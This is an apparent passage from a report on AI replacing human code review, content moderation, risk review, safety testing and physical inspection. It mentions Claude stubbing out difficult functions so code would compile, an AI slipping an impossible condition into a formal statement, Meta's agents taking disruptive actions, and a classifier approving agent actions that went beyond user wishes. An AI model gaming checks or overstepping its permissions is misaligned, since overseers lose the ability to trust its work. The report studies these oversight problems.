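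The tools in these studies are all old. Current agents write much more code and probably make fewer mistakes per line, so the studies are better evidence that review can become a bottleneck than of how much review firms need today.

### Firms that require approval and a firm that forbids it

One response is to require a person to approve every change. Xu and colleagues quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that by early 2025 AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

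In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on a Financial Times report, said that Amazon now required a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, after its shopping site and app failed for some customers. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the Financial Times reporting, an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was deleted before a meeting about the incidents.

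Amazon disputes much of this. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that it does not require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. In a statement, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. Fortune quotes the company as saying that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that AI was at fault in an earlier outage at its cloud business. GeekWire reports that the company blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set access permissions.

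Amazon is therefore a doubtful example of a firm that added human review after AI failures. If its account is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the incident, because a person made the change. Outages also followed job cuts at Meta, as Orosz reports in *The Pulse* (2026), but the company had moved many engineers to other work at the same time.

A rule like the one in the reports would add review work without creating a reviewer's job. Suppose a senior engineer works with six junior engineers, who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the changes takes 15 hours a week. If better AI doubles the number of changes, reviewing them as carefully takes 30 hours, and the senior engineer has to give up most other work or approve changes faster. A firm that counts approvals will not notice if the engineer spends less time on each one.

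StrongDM, a security software company, forbids people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). AI agents work from specifications of what the software should do and scenarios for testing it, and they revise the code until it passes. Willison (2026), a developer who saw a demonstration before StrongDM published its account, compares this to a "dark factory", where robots can work with the lights off.

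StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. In effect, it runs a very long chain of AI steps and has people judge the product by its behaviour. This can work well if the test scenarios cover what matters and the agents cannot write code that merely passes them.

StrongDM may not be saving money on review. McCarthy suggests a firm should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each human engineer. Over 230 working days, that comes to $230,000, more than twice the median pay of a US software tester. StrongDM gains speed, because its agents never wait for a person to read their work.

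StrongDM's rules show that a firm is willing to stop reading code, but they don't show whether that was the right decision. Its customers bear some of the risk, since a flaw in security software can expose the firms that use it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach changes who is responsible for how software behaves, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

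### How one engineer approved a million lines

Some firms have AI review code first and leave people to check the process. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026, cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and added just over a million lines of code. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

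One person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, to read about a million lines of code. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner relied mainly on three other checks.

The first was Bun's existing tests. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one version of Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six supported platforms, and made sure the tests were really running.

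Claude also reviewed its own code. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they found that code that had compiled without errors and looked plausible would release a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, then release it again.

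Finally, Sumner read the reviewers' output to see whether they were catching differences between the old and new code, and compared much of the code side by side himself. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of correcting each instance. For example, Claude at one stage made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

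By July, people had found 19 new bugs caused by the translation, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In another case, Claude had put in a value that a comment marked as temporary, but it stayed in the finished program. That value cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit. A person reading the comment would probably have noticed the problem, but nobody could read every comment in a million lines.

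Nineteen errors is a small number for a change of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But the nineteen are only the errors people had found within about two months. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so Anthropic and Sumner both had an interest in a good result.

A translation is also much easier to check than new software, because the old program shows what the new one should do. People had spent years building the tests that made this rewrite possible. A firm that starts a new product without such tests cannot use them to replace reading the code.

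### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a million tests cover roughly 0.02% of them.

| Method | What it covers | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Whatever the reader notices | Time for each change |
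| Ordinary tests | The inputs somebody chose | The right result for each input |
| Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs | Many more inputs, but not all | A sign of failure to look for, such as a crash |
| Formal proof | Every input that the proof allows for | The property to prove and an accurate model of the program |

Proofs about software used to take experts years, so most firms couldn't afford them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, or collections of reusable code.

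Anthropic began with existing fuzz tests and turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical statement that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked every step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, and took a few weeks.

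OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs to verify existing software. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 450,000 hours. No one has to read them, because the proof checker Rocq rejects any proof that contains a wrong step, regardless of who or what wrote it, whereas an AI reviewer can approve code that is wrong. While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

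The guarantee covers only the libraries' chosen entry points and assumes a particular type of processor, a simplified model of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. It also doesn't cover wrong answers that never cause a crash, such as the wrong tax rate for every customer, unless a fuzz test already checked for them.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers mistakes of this kind, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These mistakes rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. Language models can help find them, and in Anthropic's tests the simplest ways of using the models worked best. AI may therefore take over part of this search too, but someone has to decide what the rule is when it is unclear.

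*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains what can go wrong when AI also chooses the statement to prove. In one example, an AI was asked to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. But the AI added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

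This problem is common. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics. The proof checker could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another test, AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software with almost perfect syntax, but the descriptions matched the code's behaviour only about 46% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but the 3^x example is easy to check.

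Anthropic and Theorem avoided some of these problems by starting from tests already in use and from the compiled program. Somebody still had to decide that freedom from crashes was worth proving, and that the model of the processor and operating system was accurate enough. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but warns that people mean many things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

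Checking a specification may take far fewer hours than checking code. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that for some types of work, such as translating programs, people can define once what counts as correct and then apply that definition to any number of programs. Suppose the definition takes 200 hours to write and check, while reviewing each program by hand takes two. The definition saves time after 100 programs, and after 1,000 it has saved 1,800 hours. The firm needs far fewer people to write the definition than to review every program by hand, though those who write it need more skill than most reviewers.

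### Which tasks moved, vanished and grew

Developers and automated tests have been taking over routine testing from testers since before 2014, and AI now writes and runs many of those tests. AI has also started to take over reading code, with people checking a sample of the code or the AI reviewers' work. Where human approval remains, it mostly comes from engineers who also have other work. These changes are consistent with the recent fall in the number of US testers, but they do not prove that AI caused it.

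Some review tasks have disappeared without an AI reviewer taking them over. When Bun was written in the programming language Zig, reviewers had to check by hand that the program released each piece of memory exactly once. Bun has since moved to Rust, whose compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, rejects many such mistakes automatically. Programmers have switched off some of these checks in about 4% of the new code, and only there do reviewers still have to do the old task. StrongDM has stopped having humans read code at all, but there is little sign yet that most firms will follow.

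The clearest growth in human review work is in checking what AI finds. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to search open-source software for security flaws, and the model flagged 6,202 that it rated high or critical. When Anthropic reported the results, people, mostly at six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Their judgment was useful even though the AI was usually right, because maintainers need to know which flaws to fix first.

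Poor AI-generated reports can make review work unbearable. The open-source project cURL used to pay people who reported security flaws. Xu and colleagues write that it ended the programme in January 2026, after AI-generated reports took up reviewers' time without leading to useful findings.

Even good reports of flaws create work that may go unpaid. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, have become a major bottleneck in handling the flaws AI finds. If each of the 4,450 flaws still awaiting assessment took four hours, the backlog would occupy about ten people for a year. Other AI searches will add to that, but ten jobs would offset very little of the recent fall in US testing jobs.

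## Content moderation, product risk review and AI developers' safety teams

Large social media companies pay content moderators to decide whether posts and accounts break a platform's rules, and product risk reviewers to check new features for possible harm to users before launch. Neither job earns revenue, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on people outside the company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been automating both jobs since 2025.

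### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta's product teams used to need approval from risk assessors before releasing an update. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), based on internal documents, described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The product team now fills in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system immediately lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team decides whether to request a review.

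The plan therefore took away much of the reviewers' power to stop a launch, regardless of how many reviewers remained. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping people for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the system's decisions. But the documents show that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

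Job cuts followed in October 2025. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that more standardised and automated reviews meant "we don't need as many roles in some areas", according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number of jobs cut at more than 100. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, so the cut was probably a few per cent of that total.

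Radical Compliance doubts that AI explains the cut. Protti's memo mentioned consistent, automated processes, which may only mean better forms and ordinary software. Meta had also hired heavily in the early 2020s. The teams seem to have handled Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which runs until 2039. If so, a legal duty to review did not protect every reviewer's job.

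In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) describes Meta's new risk review system as helping experts. AI usually does a first pass, and experts double-check it and concentrate on new and important cases. Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year, and Protti wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

A company can keep a promise that experts will double-check and still make very large staff cuts. Suppose Meta does 30,000 reviews a year and each used to take an expert four hours. That is 120,000 hours, or 60 people working 2,000 hours each. If experts now give 90% of the reviews a ten-minute check and still spend four hours on each of the others, the total is 16,500 hours, or about eight people.

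### From outside moderators to language models

Meta reduced some kinds of moderation before it had better AI to do the work. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, where volunteers now write and rate notes on misleading posts. It also stopped using automated systems to look for less severe violations and waited for users to report them instead, according to its human rights report (Meta, 2026).

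The larger change for moderators came in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of this work over the next few years and that the company would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these vendors include Accenture.

Meta reported that in early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said it also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The company promised to deploy each system only once that system had consistently outperformed existing methods.

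On 20 May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of Project OT, the plan behind the cut. Executives had considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, with AI agents doing the work and a few staff supervising them. Hours before the layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called off planning for a second round in November, for reasons Reuters could not establish.

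One possible reason is that the agents had performed worse than hoped. Changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms had risen 220% in a year, but changes that reached users had risen only 36%, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Major technical and security incidents had risen 40%, and staff spent 70% more time resolving them. An internal post quoted by TechSpot warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute." If the figures for code and incidents cover the same systems, incidents per code change fell by more than half, but there were so many more changes that the work of resolving incidents still grew.

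Moderation continued to move to AI. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that Meta wanted to reach 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of 2026. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the first to lose work would be contractors whose contracts Meta did not renew.

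Hutchinson (2026) describes the share of tasks that AI would handle, although its headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the figure as a target for staff. If AI's share of a category rises from 50% to 90%, the requests left for people fall by 80%. If the remaining requests are the hard ones and take three times as long, human hours fall by only 40%.

By November, some Meta employees were describing "skeleton teams". They told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, as summarised in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports one employee as saying that even people who knew someone at Meta found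 it hard to reach anyone who could help.

Meta answered that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

### What the averages leave out

The employees and Meta could both be right, because average performance can improve while performance on the most important cases gets worse. Suppose there are 1,300 minor violations and 100 severe ones, and a severe one does 100 times as much harm. Human moderators find 920 of the minor violations and 80 of the severe ones. AI finds 1,040 and 60, which is 10% more in total, but the violations it misses do almost 80% more harm. An overall figure can't show whether this is happening. AI could also be better than humans at finding severe violations, and Meta's results on sexual solicitation and scams suggest that it does well on at least some serious ones.

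The same problem arises with languages. Suppose human reviewers make ten mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language, while AI makes eight in the most-used languages, which account for 90% of decisions, and 15 in the rest. Overall, AI makes 8.7 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, 13% fewer than human reviewers, but users of the less common languages face 50% more mistakes than before.

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't measure how well the systems work in each language, and Meta's human rights report lists the difficulty of moderating some languages as a risk. Still, even mediocre AI may be an improvement in languages for which Meta had no reviewers.

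A mistake also counts once in the average, whether Meta corrects it in an hour or never. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives Meta's count for the third quarter of 2025 as at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Roughly one removal in ten was wrong, although wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of all posts. If one in a hundred of those mistakes led to an appeal that took a person five minutes, the appeals would take about 44,000 hours a quarter, or 88 reviewers working 500 hours each. Appeals against correct removals would add to that.

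The timing of a moderation error also matters, because restoring an account later cannot make up for the time it was down. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings during a national day of protest that the coalition was organising. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events.

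Meta ran the tests itself. The published summary leaves out which posts the tests included, how Meta decided the right answers and how the results varied by language. According to heise, some employees say the company has too few measures of how well the AI performs, but Meta rejects this criticism.

Meta is also starting to use AI to estimate how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If this AI misses the same kinds of violations as the AI that removes content, Meta will count those violations neither as removed nor as remaining. Human measurement has problems too. Meta's estimate of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

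Meta's regular figures don't show a collapse. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June. Instagram's figure was a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025. The amount of violating content was stable in most categories. Nudity on Facebook fell, which Meta attributes to language models, while violent content rose by about a third, which it attributes to world events. But these figures end five months before the employees spoke, and a company can raise the share of its removals that are correct by removing only the obvious cases.

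Outside counts point the other way but are hard to interpret. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, though it may simply have heard about more of them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, so worse moderation by AI may not be the cause of that increase.

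### What Meta kept for people

Meta said that people would continue to design, train and evaluate the AI, and would make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about reports to law enforcement and appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled. In product review, it kept people for new and complex risks.

Meta promised that people would "play a key role" in decisions on appeals, but this doesn't guarantee that a person will read each one. The Next Web's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged Hanson's accounts for deletion in March, rejected an appeal a week later and allowed no further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

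Meta's spokesman said that older tools, not the new AI, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. The cases are therefore poor evidence about the new systems' accuracy, though better evidence about the appeals process. Another user, Athenia Rodney, sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered her accounts only after the newspaper intervened.

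In one case Meta promised faster human review under pressure from a court. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent. Meta denied this and blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered equal treatment and set a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day Meta disobeyed. Wallace reports that Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

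The $98,000 fine alone can hardly have persuaded Meta. Verdict reported the company's second-quarter revenue as $60.8 billion, or about $98,000 every 13 seconds. The prospect of further court orders in a large market probably mattered more. The promise also covered only a few accounts, whose owners had lawyers and a court's attention, unlike ordinary users whose accounts are wrongly deleted.

### TikTok's moderators

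TikTok's cuts in Germany replaced some moderators with AI and others with cheaper workers. In 2025 the company planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin, where it employed 400 people, and give the work to AI or outside contractors (Eurofound, 2025). TikTok said it wanted to work more efficiently and that users would not notice a difference (TechCentral.ie, *TikTok replaces 150 German employees with AI*, 2025).

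The moderators had helped to train the AI that would replace them, and in July they held what heise's *Berlin* calls the first strike at a social network in Germany. Their union, ver.di, argued in *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) that working conditions at the contractors were much worse. One moderator told ZNetwork that AI would miss videos glorifying eating disorders because it doesn't understand context. That claim was about the AI of 2025, and nobody tested it by comparing moderators and AI on the same videos.

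The strikes at TikTok in Berlin improved the terms of the layoffs but did not save the moderators' jobs. An arbitration committee set severance pay of at least €17,000, and the union ended its campaign without a collective agreement, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*.

TikTok announced in August 2025 that several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain were at risk. It planned to move work to other European offices and outside firms, and said automated systems already made more than 85% of its content removals. The Communication Workers Union called the AI immature and said the announcement came just before staff were due to vote on union recognition. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, questioned whether the cuts would make users less safe.

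TikTok's cuts moved some work to contractors, whereas Meta's cuts took work away from them. TikTok would have had no reason to hire contractors if AI could do all of a moderator's job, so some human review survived, but with a different employer and probably lower pay. Those jobs would appear as losses in a count of TikTok's own employees.

### Ability, cost and politics

Companies tend to describe all these cuts as improvements in efficiency, but the evidence about their causes varies.

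| Cut | Evidence that AI could do the work | Evidence of other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's US fact-checkers, 2025 | None, since volunteers took over | New policy on speech after Donald Trump's election |
| Meta's risk reviewers, 2025 | Some, for routine reviews | Faster launches, earlier over-hiring |
| Meta's outside moderators, 2026 | Meta's own tests | Reported savings of billions of dollars a year |
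| Meta's 8,000 jobs, 2026 | Weak, since the agents disappointed | Cost cutting during heavy spending on AI |
| TikTok's moderators, 2025 | Partial, since contractors took some work | Cheaper labour, fewer offices |

The argument that firms replace reviewers because AI can do the work is strongest for Meta's outside moderators, because Meta at least compared them with AI. But Meta also stands to save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that cost is the motive. Ability and cost may both be reasons, because a firm that wants to save money will look first at jobs that AI does well.

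SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta wanted the May layoffs to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $300,000 a year, cutting them would save Meta $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of the $130 billion or more it plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Meta was not cutting jobs for lack of customers, as its revenue rose 28% in the second quarter. The savings may have mattered more as a signal to investors, some of whom were questioning the infrastructure spending.

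### Safety teams at AI developers

AI developers employ people to test new models for dangerous abilities and monitor how they behave in use. These reviewers can delay a product that rivals are racing to match, so they face some of the same pressure as Meta's risk reviewers.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its small mission alignment team and moved the members to other work. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation. Members of a dissolved team may continue the same work elsewhere, but they may lose a leader who can object to a launch.

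Testing time is a better measure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That reasonably explains the shorter time for checks that a program can repeat on every model, but it is less convincing for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

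The company was still willing to pay for senior safety staff. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness, responsible for its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. One such hire may improve decisions without adding many hours of testing.

AI is also taking over the approval of individual actions. Claude Code originally asked its user before doing anything risky. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and it introduced an optional mode in which an AI classifier decides instead. Someone who almost always clicks "yes" may stop reading the requests, though the 93% doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests were presumably harmless. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%.

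A monitor like this can still leave work for people if it passes them the suspicious cases. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and the monitor flags 1,000 actions, including 16 of the harmful ones. At five minutes each, checking the flags takes about 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. But only about one flag in 60 is real, and people tend to lose concentration on work like that. The developer could save most of what it pays those reviewers by having a second AI check the flags, but it would then need people to find out whether the two systems miss the same harmful actions.

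## Factory and track inspectors, safety drivers and second readers

Physical industries give a better idea of what happens to errors when a machine takes over a human check, because recalled cars, derailed trains, road crashes and tumours are easier for outsiders to count than the posts that Meta's AI wrongly leaves up. But those counts may not be available until years after the decision to automate.

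### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford gave automated systems more of its quality work while many of its most experienced engineers were leaving. In June 2026 its executives said this had gone badly. "We had been relying more and more on automated quality systems," chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said in a Bloomberg report, which appears on SupplyChainBrain as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that simply giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. The company hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to help fix the problem.

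Ford's executives spoke of people who had left before the company could pass on what they knew, and Poon was vague about why they had left, according to Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*. Many of the 350 engineers were not rehires. Fortune (2026) reports that some came from suppliers, and Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* reports that Ford promoted others from within. Some headlines, and Ziegler (2026) in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, instead describe Ford firing engineers because of AI and then hiring the same people back.

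Review is only part of the veterans' work. They run compulsory meetings about quality problems and look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers, and have reprogrammed the AI tools and improved their training data. Ford still relies heavily on automation, with more than 100,000 AI-powered tests that it can repeat after a late change to a car's software. It has also set up a 40-person software quality team. So Ford went back to experienced people partly to make its automated checks work, and if they succeed, it may need fewer of them later.

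The hiring has probably paid for itself. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said falling warranty and recall costs were contributing to savings of "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". If each veteran costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million. They would cover that if they produced even a quarter of a $300 million saving.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a year in a survey by the research firm JD Power, but the survey covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford still recalls more cars than any other company in the United States. Galhotra describes recalls as a "lagging indicator", which is fair, since many involve cars Ford built years ago. This delay also means nobody will know for some time how well the newest cars last.

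### Boeing's second inspections

At Boeing, a quality inspector checked and signed for each job after a mechanic finished it. In early 2019 the company planned to drop this second inspection for thousands of routine tasks. Mechanics would vouch for their own work, and Boeing expected better tools, such as wrenches that record how tightly they fasten a bolt, to prevent or detect many errors. The machinists' union told the Seattle Times that Boeing could cut up to about 900 inspector jobs in the Seattle area within two years.

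Those cuts did not last, and may never have been made in full. In January 2024, Boeing said it had 20% more inspectors in its commercial aircraft business than in 2019. It said this just after a panel covering an unused door blew out in flight on an Alaska Airlines 737 delivered about ten weeks earlier.

According to the official investigation, workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Nobody created the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check it. This suggests that the 2019 plan was not to blame, since more inspectors would not have helped unless one happened to look behind the cabin wall. Inspection works only if the work reliably reaches inspectors, and a firm cannot tell whether it does by counting them.

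### Track inspectors

US rules that date from 1971 require inspectors to look at most busy main lines twice a week. They usually drive along the rails in a truck and get out when something seems wrong. Railroads also have machines on locomotives or railcars that use lasers and cameras to measure track geometry (the spacing, height and alignment of the rails).

Railroads have always been free to use these machines as often as they like, and need the regulator's permission only to do fewer visual inspections. In FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*, derailment investigator Gary Wolf compares doing both to installing automatic tolls and keeping the toll collectors. The dispute is therefore about whether a railroad should have to keep paying for human inspections once it has the machines.

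Automated inspection did better than visual inspection in trials, at least for track geometry. In two years of testing at the railroad BNSF, visual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, compared with 4.54 on the lines with machines and fewer visual inspections, according to an Associated Press report in The Hill, *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Frequent measurement also seems to have improved the track. FreightWaves reports that the rate of geometry defects fell by 63% on BNSF's line between Los Angeles and Chicago, and that Norfolk Southern's defect rate fell nearly fivefold on its test lines.

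These results are weaker evidence about faults that the machines do not measure. Tony Cardwell, president of the track workers' union, called the technology "a glorified tape measure". The union says it cannot detect rotting ties, cracked rails, shifting stone under the track or plants growing into a train's path. The railroads answer that rotten ties and shifting stone eventually move the rails, and the machine then detects the movement. That may be true, but the damage has to spread first. A washout after a storm may not leave time for that, though railroads also make special inspections after severe weather.

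In 2023 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) thought that no combination of available technologies could find every defect its rules cover, according to Railway Age's *FRA to Congress*. Six large railroads had run test programmes by then (Federal Railroad Administration, 2023), but several never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their tests could not show what happens when people inspect less often.

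### What people and machines each find

The union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), argues on its website that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. On the same page, it describes the other 74% as a share of the defects that human inspectors identified. That is not a share of all track defects, because it excludes those the inspectors missed, including most of the geometry defects that machines are good at finding.

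The union's counts from the railroads' filings are more useful. Before BNSF reduced its visual inspections, its inspectors reported 7,142 defects and its machines reported 719. Only 156 of the inspectors' defects concerned geometry, so the machines found about 80% of the geometry defects, if the two counts do not overlap. But the inspectors found at least 42 geometry defects serious enough to slow trains by two or more speed classes, while the machines found only ten. The machines passed less often, which may explain some of this difference. Still, it suggests that visual inspection helps find geometry defects.

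How often somebody looks matters because a defect can cause a derailment while it waits. Suppose inspections are T days apart and each one catches a share d of the defects present. If a defect can appear at any time, it waits on average

T × (1/d − 1/2)

The table applies this formula to three kinds of defect, using invented catch rates. It assumes that the machine runs once a month and finds every geometry defect but nothing else.

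| Defect | Two visual inspections a week, no machine | One a week, plus the machine | Two a month, plus the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (people catch 5% each time) | 68 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| Loose fastening (people catch 50%) | 5 days | 11 days | 23 days |
| Blocked track (people catch 100%) | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |

The machine finds geometry defects much sooner, and once it is in use, additional visual inspections make almost no difference to how soon those defects are found. For all other defects, halving the visual inspections doubles the time it takes to find them. Whether the track becomes safer overall depends on which defects cause derailments, and a simple count of defects doesn't show that.

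Norfolk Southern told the regulator that inspectors on its test lines found more defects in switches and other complicated track because they spent less time looking for geometry defects. In the example, if the extra attention raised the catch rate for loose fastenings from 50% to 80%, one inspection a week would find them as quickly as two did before. But Roy Morrison, the union's safety director, argues that inspectors who see their track twice a week know it well enough to sense a problem before they can name it. If so, fewer visits might lower the catch rate.

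Norfolk Southern's argument also depends on the railroad keeping its inspectors. The company said fewer visual inspections would not affect staffing. Brad Kerchof, its former director of research and tests, supports the change but worries about layoffs. He points out that if required inspections fall from twice a week to twice a month, a railroad could give one inspector a territory four times as large and lay off three others. It would then have too few people for emergencies such as floods.

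### The regulator's compromise

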